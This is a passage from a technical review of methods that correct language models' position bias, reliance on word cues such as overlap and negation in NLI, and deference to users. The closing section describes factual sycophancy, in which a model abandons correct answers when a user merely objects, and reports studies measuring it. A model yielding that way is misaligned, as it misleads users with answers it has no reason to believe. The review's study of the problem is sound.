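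Such patterns depend little on the meaning of the text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each of ten words contributed to four open models' prediction of the next word. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern across positions, with correlations above 0.99. From layer to layer, the weight on early words shrank and the weight on recent words grew, until the last layer relied almost entirely on the word just before the prediction. Relying on the nearest words is usually a sensible way to predict the next one.

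Attention sinks also favour the beginning of the input. In many transformers, some attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. One explanation is that a head's weights have to sum to 1 even when there is nothing useful to attend to, and the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to.

### Making attention order-free

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes how the model calculates attention. Its method, PINE, works on a trained model without further training. It treats part of the prompt, such as retrieved articles or two answers the model has to compare, as a set of documents whose order should not matter.

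1. Every document can attend to every other document, before or after it. Within a document, tokens still see only earlier tokens, so the order of the words survives.
2. For each document, PINE calculates how relevant each of the others is, using attention weights without position encoding and adjusting for length.
3. The document that is doing the attending takes the last position. The others line up before it, with the most relevant one closest.
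4. Text after the documents, including the answer the model is writing, ranks the documents by relevance in the same way.

PINE repeats this in every layer. No step uses the order in which the user supplied the documents, so the output can't depend on that order.

The best-known results come from tests in which a model had to choose the better of two answers to a problem. The table gives the accuracy of six of the nine models on the reasoning problems in RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgments. The averages are calculated from the two columns before them.

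| Accuracy (%) | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

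Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points over the random order in most cases, but only four of the nine gains are in that range. The full range is 0.8 to 11.7 points.

But this baseline is oddly low for four of the nine models. In a random order, each pair appears in one of its two possible orders, so accuracy should be near the average for the two orders. For these four models it is 5 to 9 points lower, which is too much for chance. Measured against that average, the mean gain over all nine models drops from about 7 points to between 3 and 4. Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing and Qwen1.5-72B loses nearly 7 points.

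The remaining improvement makes sense because a model whose choice flips with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 50% on such pairs. A judgment that doesn't depend on order can beat that whenever the content gives the model some evidence about which answer is better. The largest gains over the average, 8 to 10 points, were in two small models, Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-4B, which had previously scored close to chance.

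Removing order completely doesn't guarantee an improvement. An older method, parallel context windows, stops documents from attending to each other and gives them all the same positions, so its output doesn't depend on their order either. But Llama-3-8B scored only 56.5% with it on the reasoning problems, almost 9 points below random order without correction and 17 below PINE. The model has to read each answer without reference to the other, which makes them harder to compare.

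PINE worked less well on long prompts. When Llama-3-70B had to find an answer in one of several documents, PINE raised average accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents and lowered it by 2.0 with 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that the relevance scores become less reliable as the number of documents grows. PINE also made inference take about twice as long for judging and about eight times as long with 20 documents.

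### An unfamiliar format

McIlroy-Young and colleagues developed set-based prompting, a method similar to parallel context windows. It gives all the options of a question the same starting position and prevents them from attending to one another. The rest of the prompt works as usual. They proved that reordering the options then has no effect on the output, which left open how the method affects accuracy.

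For the Llama 2 models, accuracy on MMLU was within or above the middle half of the results from all 24 possible orders. For Llama 3, accuracy was as low as with the worst order. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed between two limits measured with the original and reversed orders. This test is lenient because the lower limit counts only questions that the model got right in both orders, so it is usually below the model's accuracy in either order.

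McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the losses: the model does less computation, it processes each option without access to the others, and its internal representations differ from any it produced in training. In a retrieval test with 10 documents, splitting the documents into a few parallel groups gave higher accuracy than keeping them all in sequence or processing them all in parallel. Using more groups removes more of the order dependence but makes the input less like ordinary text.

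If models lose accuracy partly because the set-based format is unfamiliar, training on it should help. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained a model on prompts in this format. Its accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks improved significantly, it became more robust to reordering, and its general language modelling did not get worse. So at least some of the original drop in accuracy probably came from the unfamiliar format rather than from missing information about order that would have been useful.

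### Moving documents to where the model reads best

Attention sorting rearranges the prompt without changing the architecture. It measures how much attention each document receives when the model starts to answer, then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where many models use them best. A relevant document in a position that gets little attention may not move far enough the first time, so the original method repeats the procedure, typically five times.

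Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, asked whether correcting the attention scores for position would make the repetition unnecessary. Their method uses the documents that received little attention, which are probably irrelevant, to estimate how much attention each position receives regardless of content. It then subtracts this estimate from the scores, or divides them by it, and sorts the documents once. The table gives accuracy on 600 questions. Each question came with about 28,000 tokens of documents, and one document contained the answer.

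| Accuracy (%) | Strongly biased model (YaRN-Llama-2-7B) | Weakly biased model (Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 35.83 | 72.83 |
| One sort | 47.17 | 94.83 |
| One sort with position correction | 55.83 | 94.83 |
| Five sorts | 70.67 | 95.50 |

The correction added 8.67 points for the strongly biased model and nothing for the weakly biased one. In the weakly biased model, a single uncorrected sort already put the right document at position 165 of about 166 on average, so there was no error left to correct. Even in the strongly biased model, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. Repeated sorting must therefore do more than cancel a fixed preference, though the experiment doesn't show what.

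The reported gain of 8.67 points is probably too high, because the settings, including the choice between subtraction and division, were tuned for each model on the same questions used to score it. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. Both models date from the Llama 2 generation.

### When the preference comes with an ability

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a preference for position can be a by-product of something useful. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on memory tasks from psychology, which let them control exactly what the models had to remember. Each task used lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven items.

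Models trained on free recall remembered nearly the whole list and tended to begin with the first items. Models trained on running span did best on the items nearest the end. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy on the full list followed the U-shaped "lost in the middle" pattern. The Llama model still recalled almost the whole list but now began from either the start or the end.

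The preference for recent items matches the task. Running span always requires the last item, but requires the seventh from last only when the model has to produce the last seven. This preference therefore resembles one for a label that is actually more common. The preference for early items needs another explanation, because free recall requires every item equally. The same preference appeared in a recurrent network, which also processes text from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions. These models differ in other ways, but the contrast supports the idea that one-way processing is part of the cause.

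Salvatore and colleagues then disrupted the attention sinks by applying dropout, which randomly sets values to zero, to the layers where the first token received an average attention weight above 0.8. In free recall, this removed the preference for early items but also lowered the GPT-2 models' recall over the entire list, with the largest loss at the first item. In running span, no model's accuracy changed significantly. When the researchers disrupted attention to other positions in the smaller GPT-2, recall fell only at the disrupted position and its neighbours.

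The preference for early items is therefore partly functional. The attention sink appears to help the model retrieve items from anywhere in the list, with an advantage for the first items as a by-product. A correction that disables the sink removes both the help and the advantage, but it would seem harmless if tested only on recent items. PriDe avoids this problem because it adjusts the output and leaves the network intact, but it needs a short list of possible answers and cannot even out attention over a long document.

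The result may not carry over fully to larger models. Dropping out parts of whole layers probably disrupts more than the sinks, and recalling a handful of recent items is an easier task that may withstand more damage of any kind. In the Llama model, disrupting the sinks during both tasks mainly reduced performance on items near the start of the list. It did not significantly reduce the model's performance on a separate task, which required completing a sequence taken from anywhere in the list.

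### How much bias remains in larger models

In a broad check of newer models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*) put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. The right answer's letter and place changed together, so the figures combine preferences for both. All the models ran without their "thinking" modes, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

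| Gap between positions | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
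| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B in the version with five solved examples. The examples may have contributed to the drop, since their answers may not be spread evenly across the letters. Li and colleagues conclude that scale reduces the bias. The smallest model was more biased than the others, but the trend among the larger models is uneven. For instance, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when it answered directly.

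Reasoning made a more consistent difference. Without examples, an instruction to think step by step reduced the gap in six of the eight models, and DeepSeek-V4's gap was only 1.5 points with this instruction. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of 8.1 points when it reasoned step by step after five examples.

The bias was often larger in other languages, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic but only 2.6 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages tested.

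The "lost in the middle" effect has also shrunk. GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points when the document containing the answer was in the middle of the prompt. Li and colleagues tested newer models with 20 documents in four languages, and for the four largest models no gap between positions exceeded 6.3 points. In English, their gaps were 2.1 to 2.7 points, and some of that may be chance because there were only 500 questions per language. Most models still did somewhat better when the answer was near the beginning or end.

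Thinking modes made accuracy still more even across positions but required more computation. To see why, Li and colleagues examined 65 document-based questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with thinking than without. In about two thirds of them, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had overlooked the most relevant one. Thinking seems to have helped largely by improving how the model compared documents, which also makes their order matter less.

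DeepSeek-V4 scored lower on MMLU with thinking than without it. Li and colleagues suspect that it overthought simple questions. Removing a position bias is very unlikely to have caused the lower score, because the model had almost none left to remove. A separate correction would therefore also do little for such a model. Its accuracy differed by only 1.5 points between the best and worst positions, so raising every position to the level of the best would add less than 1.5 points to the average. The drawbacks of a method that slows the model down or changes its input format could easily outweigh that gain. Correction can help small models that answer directly far more.

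## Correcting reliance on word cues

Models often treat the word "not" as if it determined the answer by itself. A perfect model could ignore the order of the options in a question, but it would still need "not" because the word can change the correct answer. A correction therefore has to weaken the model's reliance on "not" while leaving it able to use the word.

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set, MultiNLI (MNLI), has about 393,000 pairs. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many saved time by negating the premise to write a contradiction, so "not" came to predict that label. Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are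 mostly entailments.

Classifiers can label many MNLI pairs correctly from word cues alone. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses. It labelled 52.5% of MNLI pairs correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. A classifier built on features such as shared words and the presence of "not" reached 65.4%.

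### The HANS test

The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. A model that equates overlap with entailment is right on only that half.

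The four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, came close to this pattern. They were nearly always right on the entailments and mostly scored below 10% on the rest. Crowd workers also found the sentences hard, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did equally well on both kinds of sentences, so their mistakes had some other cause.

MNLI provides little training signal against the heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with complete overlap that support it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model can label these 133 pairs correctly with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation.

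McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. The models now did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order, which failed wherever order matters. Ordinary MNLI accuracy barely rose for BERT (84.1% to 84.4%) and a recurrent network (77.3% to 77.6%), but it fell from 72.4% to 66.0% for the model without word order and from 67.0% to 63.9% for one based on parse trees. The model without word order got worse because the new examples contradicted the overlap heuristic and it had nothing better to replace it with, since it cannot distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

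BERT could also learn a new shortcut from the new examples. In one variant, the researchers left out passive sentences that entail their hypotheses but kept many passive sentences that do not. BERT then scored 0% on the kind they left out, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

### Irrelevant and necessary cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of cue that need different treatment. They separate them with two probabilities taken from the theory of causation:

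- The *probability of necessity* of a cue for a label starts from examples that have both. It is the probability that the right label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the cue.
- The *probability of sufficiency* starts from examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the cue would make that label the right one.

They call a cue spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. An *irrelevant cue* scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing Spielberg's name with another director's would leave the sentiment positive, and adding his name to a bad review would not make it good. A *necessary cue* scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love dogs", and removing the negation removes the contradiction. But "I don't love cats" also contains a negation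 and is neutral with respect to "I love dogs".

Word overlap is also a necessary cue. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. A synonym would preserve the entailment, so the probability of necessity is high but not 1. Measuring these probabilities properly requires someone to label the altered sentences, so Joshi and colleagues mostly classify cues by judgment.

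In one of their artificial tasks, a cue is essential even though it predicts nothing by itself. The input is a list of ten symbols, and the answer is 1 if either the first two symbols are identical or the symbol 2 appears somewhere, but not both. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. If the 2 is deleted, no rule can score better than 50%. Yet the answer is 1 in half of the lists that contain a 2 and in half of those that do not, so the 2 would look harmless to delete to anyone who only counted cues and labels.

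The log-odds formula from the section on test data would also give this cue a push of zero. It does not apply here because it assumes that the cue and the core content are independent given the label, and the meaning of the 2 depends entirely on the rest of the list. The effect of a negation word similarly depends on the rest of the sentence, which may be why the penalties described earlier made MNLI predictions worse when they reduced a model's reliance on negation.

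### Erasing a cue and balancing the data

Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant cue they created. They added "!!" to the end of a quarter of the MNLI hypotheses and made sure 90% of these were labeled "neutral". The model was RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT.

In the first experiment, Joshi and colleagues erased each cue from the model's internal representation of the sentences. The method trains a linear classifier to detect the cue, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier can no longer find the cue. Erasing overlap took about 300 rounds, and the model's accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment dropped sharply at the same point. Erasing "!!" made no significant difference, so the loss probably came from what the removed directions contained, not just from how many there were. The researchers reported this group of pairs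 because its accuracy fell most, so the average loss should be smaller.

The second experiment tested balancing. The researchers selected training pairs so that the three labels were equally common, which broke the link between cue and label. They trained one model only on pairs with "!!", and its accuracy was about the same on pairs with and without the cue. They trained another only on pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise. It did poorly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, especially on entailments.

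High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. To infer "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week", a model needs to know that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms. To infer that someone living in northern Canada lives in a cold place, it needs a fact about the world, and it seldom learns such facts from high-overlap pairs. Training on only the high-overlap pairs is a harsh test of balancing, since a developer would normally keep both groups in the training data. But the result shows that breaking the link between a necessary cue and the label does not guarantee equal accuracy with and without the cue.

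Balancing does not remove a necessary cue from the model. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could read each cue from the model's representation, on a scale where higher means easier. Balancing lowered the figure for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but the figure for overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. A model has to register overlap to judge entailment, so the second result does not mean the correction failed.

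### Two tests of the same heuristic

It is also hard to measure how much a model relies on a necessary cue. A tester can change an irrelevant cue and see whether the prediction stays the same, but changing word overlap may also change the right answer. The alternative is to keep the overlap high and vary the rest of the sentence, as HANS does, but this introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI test pairs that have more than 80% overlap.

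| Accuracy (%) | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MNLI high overlap, entailment | MNLI high overlap, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large is badly misled by overlap according to the first test, but hardly at all according to the second. HANS contains many constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". A model that has not learned how these constructions affect entailment will fail on them, even if it would use that knowledge instead of overlap once it had learned it.

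The 93.6% may be too high, though. If the MNLI test pairs resemble the training pairs, many of the non-entailments contain a negation that gives away the label, and the second shortcut classifies those correctly. The true figure is probably between the two. A higher HANS score after the corrections below can therefore reflect less reliance on overlap, more knowledge of grammar, or both.

### Training alongside a model of the cue

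Since deleting a necessary cue does harm, several groups tried to leave it in the input and change what the model learns from it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues independently arrived at the same method, called a *product of experts*:

1. Train a small model that sees only the cue, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.
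2. Freeze it and train the main model on the full text, adjusting the main model so that the two models' combined prediction fits the labels.
3. Discard the cue-only model and use the main model alone.

The combined prediction multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1:

combined probability ∝ main model's probability × cue-only model's probability

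Suppose there are two labels, and 90% of the training pairs with full overlap are entailments. In ordinary training, each example pushes the main model's log-odds towards the right label by 1 minus the probability the model gives that label. If the main model starts at 50%, then for every ten of these pairs, nine push it towards entailment and one pushes it away, each by 0.5, so it learns to predict entailment from overlap. In the product, the cue-only model has already brought the combined probability of entailment to 90%, so the nine pairs push by 0.1 each and the tenth by 0.9. These pushes cancel out, so training doesn't push the main model to learn the cue.

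The method's justification rests on the same independence assumption as the log-odds formula. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They began each hypothesis with a token that usually matched the label but was random in a fifth of the examples, and added a second token that showed which examples those were. The cue-only model received only the first token. In the random cases, the main model learned to cancel out the cue-only model's uninformative guess. Once the cue-only model was removed, the main model was biased against the label the first token indicated, giving it a probability of 22.5% where an unbiased model would give 33%.

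The method raised accuracy from 63.2% to 71.9% on a test where the first token was always random. A variant called learned-mixin, which learns how much weight to give the cue-only model for each example, reached 75.8%. Training on random tokens from the start gave 78.9%.

Reweighting keeps a single model but gives less weight to training examples that the cue-only model gets right. On real data, correcting for word cues usually raised accuracy by a few points on HANS and lowered it by about a point on MNLI. The table shows BERT's accuracy in two groups' experiments, including a newer method described in the next part.

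| Correction of BERT for overlap | MNLI before | MNLI after | HANS before | HANS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: product of experts | 84.2 | 83.0 | 62.4 | 67.9 |
| Clark and colleagues: learned-mixin | 84.2 | 84.3 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| Clark and colleagues: reweighting | 84.2 | 83.5 | 62.4 | 69.2 |
| Utama and colleagues: product of experts | 84.6 | 83.0 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| Utama and colleagues: confidence regularisation | 84.6 | 84.7 | 61.1 | 69.1 |

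HANS results vary a lot from one training run to the next, so differences of a point or two between the methods mean little.

The better the cue-only model captured the heuristic, the more the correction raised scores on HANS and lowered accuracy on MNLI. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a talk that reviews this research, reports that BERT without the correction had an accuracy of 84.5% on MNLI and an F1 score of 36 on the HANS pairs without entailment. Correction with a cue-only model that read just the hypothesis changed these scores to 84.3% and 48. Correction with one that used shared words and negation changed them to 81.7% and 58.

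The same trade-off appeared in reading comprehension, where models tend to look for the answer in whichever sentence shares the most words with the question. Clark and colleagues tested models on passages with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The product of experts raised the F1 score on these passages from 42.5 to 47.2 but lowered it on ordinary passages from 80.6 to 78.6. Learned-mixin, with an added penalty that stops the model from ignoring the cue-only model, scored 51.8 on the altered passages and 75.9 on ordinary ones. Its gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty on the test set.

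### Lowering confidence instead

By 2020, a loss of accuracy on ordinary data looked almost inevitable. Part of the loss follows from the earlier break-even arithmetic, since overlap predicts entailment in MNLI. The product of experts also wastes data. If the cue-only model already predicts an example well, the main model learns almost nothing from that example, even about patterns other than the cue.

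Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to avoid this waste with *confidence regularisation*. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and a cue-only model. For each training example, β is the probability that the cue-only model gives the right label. They raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale:

softened probability of a label = (teacher's probability)^(1 − β) / sum of the same quantity over all labels

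A new model then trains on the softened probabilities. If β is 0, these are the same as the teacher's. If β is 0.8 and the teacher gives the three labels 90%, 5% and 5%, the softened values are about 47%, 26% and 26%. The new model therefore still learns which label is best for an easy example, but it does not learn to predict that label with high confidence.

With this method, BERT trained on MNLI gained 8 points on HANS and lost no accuracy on ordinary data, as the table shows. Training on the teacher's probabilities without any softening raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, so only part of the gain came from targeting the cue.

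The trade-off also appeared on another task, judging whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The test for the overlap heuristic was PAWS, a set of question pairs that share nearly all their words but mostly differ in meaning.

| BERT, accuracy (%) | Quora, same meaning | Quora, different meaning | PAWS, same meaning | PAWS, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
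| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularisation degraded performance less than the product of experts but also achieved much less. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A model given only the overlap got almost 80% of the Quora examples right, and it gave the right label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Softening therefore left most of the Quora labels close to uniform, so the new model had little to learn from. When the researchers added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, confidence regularisation raised overall PAWS accuracy to 77.1%, against 71.6% for an uncorrected model trained on the same data. How much a correction degrades performance thus seems to depend heavily on how many examples cannot be solved from the cue alone.

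### Hidden cues and unlearned tasks

Both methods assume that the developer knows the cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this assumption by replacing the cue-only model with a weak model trained in the ordinary way on the full input, which is expected to learn the easiest shortcuts. It then trains the main model in a product of experts with the weak model. The main model can still learn to use any cue that the weak model misses.

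Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested what a model does with such leftover cues on six tasks, three comparing lists of numbers and three using English sentences. Each training set contained a known cue, which the correction targeted, and a hidden cue, which it did not. Reliance is the probability that the model's answer agrees with the cue, so 0.5 means no reliance. The table shows BERT's results before and after training with a product of experts. Accuracy is measured on test data that contains neither cue.

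| Task | Reliance on known cue | Reliance on hidden cue | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which list starts with the greater number | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Which list has the greater sum | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0 → 80.8 |
| Divisibility of a sum | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9 → 50.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6 → 70.1 |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100.0 → 93.8 |
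| Resolving pronouns with common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 50.6 |

The correction eliminated reliance on the known cue in every task, a complete success by the usual standard, but it increased reliance on the hidden cue each time, most of all where the model could not do the task. The image experiments showed the same Whac-A-Mole effect. Reweighting also increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues describe the effect as consistent, but confidence regularisation raised reliance on the hidden cue in only three tasks and lowered it slightly or moderately in the others.

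They then removed the hidden cue from the training data, so that the known cue was the only shortcut left to correct. The corrections again eliminated most or all of BERT's reliance on that cue, but its accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed between 50% and 53%, about what guessing would give.

On the tasks BERT could learn, reweighting could either raise or lower accuracy, even though the test data contained no cue that could have helped the uncorrected model. In the comparison of first numbers, it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%, presumably because the cue had kept the model from fully learning an easy rule. On the logic task, it lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 90.0%, possibly because it reduced the effective amount of training data, as with the product of experts on MNLI. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that such corrections can help when a model can learn the task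 but relies on a shortcut anyway.

### Finding the cues a model uses

A model may not rely on a cue even if the cue appears in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the test for reliance. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains *never*", and writes each as a small program. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label. Another model then edits sentences to remove each pattern while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes.

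On MNLI, the procedure rediscovered overlap and negation without having them specified in advance. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six. The researchers then retrained each classifier's last layer on examples balanced for the confirmed patterns, which raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. In sentiment classification, they found patterns in the data but none that the model relied on, and correcting for them did not help. Correcting for a pattern the model does not rely on has no possible benefit and could still do the usual harm.

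### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

Better pretraining improved accuracy on both MNLI and HANS in models with no correction for word overlap. According to He's talk, a recurrent network without pretraining scored 78.1% on MNLI and 49.1% on HANS, BERT-base scored 84.5% and 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large scored 89.1% and 77.1%. BERT's HANS accuracy also kept rising during training after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off, so some of what looked like a fixed preference for overlap was the result of stopping training too early.

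Pretraining helps a model learn from the few training examples that contradict the heuristic, but the model still needs those examples. Deleting them from MNLI lowered accuracy on HANS even for the larger pretrained models, while deleting the same number of random examples had little effect.

Training on related tasks at the same time can help a model learn from counterexamples to a word cue. For BERT-base on the Quora task, this raised ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 91.3% and PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Deleting the counterexamples from the Quora data lowered PAWS accuracy by 7.7 points. On MNLI, the same approach raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS by 5.7 points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary data by 0.8 points, while RoBERTa-base lost about a point on both.

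Generative models can still rely on word cues. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI, with guidance about the task in ordinary language as an additional training signal. Accuracy on HANS improved, mainly on the pairs without entailment, where a model that relies on word overlap makes errors.

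### Trimming the fine-tuning update

A recent method corrects a model after fine-tuning, with no further training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from the difference between each weight matrix after fine-tuning and the same matrix before it. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest. They keep only the largest, typically 5–20% of them, and add these back to the original weights:

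new weights = original weights + largest components of the fine-tuning update

Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones.

They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks: MNLI, the Quora questions, fact-checking and toxic comments, where the cue is the mention of an identity group. The gap is the difference in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that contradict it. Among settings that lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, the best one reduced the gap in all 12 combinations of model and task. The abstract reports a largest reduction of fivefold, for toxic comments, but the largest in the detailed results is 68%, or about threefold. The smallest was 23%, for Gemma-3-1B on MNLI, and the other 11 were above 30%. The method may have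 worked better on the comments because identity terms are mostly unnecessary for judging toxicity, while overlap is necessary for judging entailment, but nobody has tested this.

Sun and Troitskii measured the small loss of accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of examples from each group, where the shortcut is much less useful than in the training data, so in-distribution accuracy could have fallen further. The trimming needs no labels, but choosing how many components to keep does, because calculating the gap requires knowing which examples fit the shortcut.

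The order of the components seems to matter. Keeping the smallest components, or a random selection, destroyed accuracy sooner relative to the reduction in the gap. LoRA, a common technique that restricts the update to a few components from the beginning of training, did not reproduce the benefit either. But trimming also moves a model back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it had not yet learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii say they cannot separate this effect from selective removal on the four tasks.

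The researchers expect selective removal to fail when the shortcut is all a model can learn from fine-tuning, and they tested this with film reviews. A marker appeared at the start of every negative training review and no positive one. The original model could already judge sentiment with about 88% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it relied on the marker, and its accuracy was 51% on a test where the marker appeared at random. Trimming the update to 5% of its components brought accuracy back to 87%, but only by undoing nearly everything the model had learned in fine-tuning. This was worthwhile here because the original model was competent. The component sizes looked almost the same as in the other four tasks, so a developer could not have used them to tell that the update contained nothing worth keeping.

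## Correcting deference to the user

If a user disputes a correct answer by saying only "I don't think that's right", the model has little reason to change it. But the user may instead provide a relevant encyclopaedia passage, which can be a good reason to drop a wrong answer. Correcting deference therefore has to stop the model from treating the user's opinion as decisive while leaving it able to use what the user writes, just as it must still be able to use a necessary word cue such as "not".

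*Factual sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse a claim it would otherwise reject because the user seems to believe it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure two kinds of changed answer separately:

- *Unsupported yielding* is the share of initially correct answers that the model gives up when the user objects without evidence.
- *Rational updating* is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when it receives real evidence.

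A model that never changes its answer scores 0% on both yielding and updating, which is the best possible score for yielding but the worst for updating. On a test that measures only yielding, it would rank above a model that updates on good evidence and occasionally yields to a bare objection.

### Objections without evidence

Even a bare objection can help, because it makes the model look at the question again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer, right or wrong, and recorded the final choice. If a model is right at first on a share a of the questions, abandons a share k of its right answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones, the objection changes accuracy by

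(1 − a)c − ak

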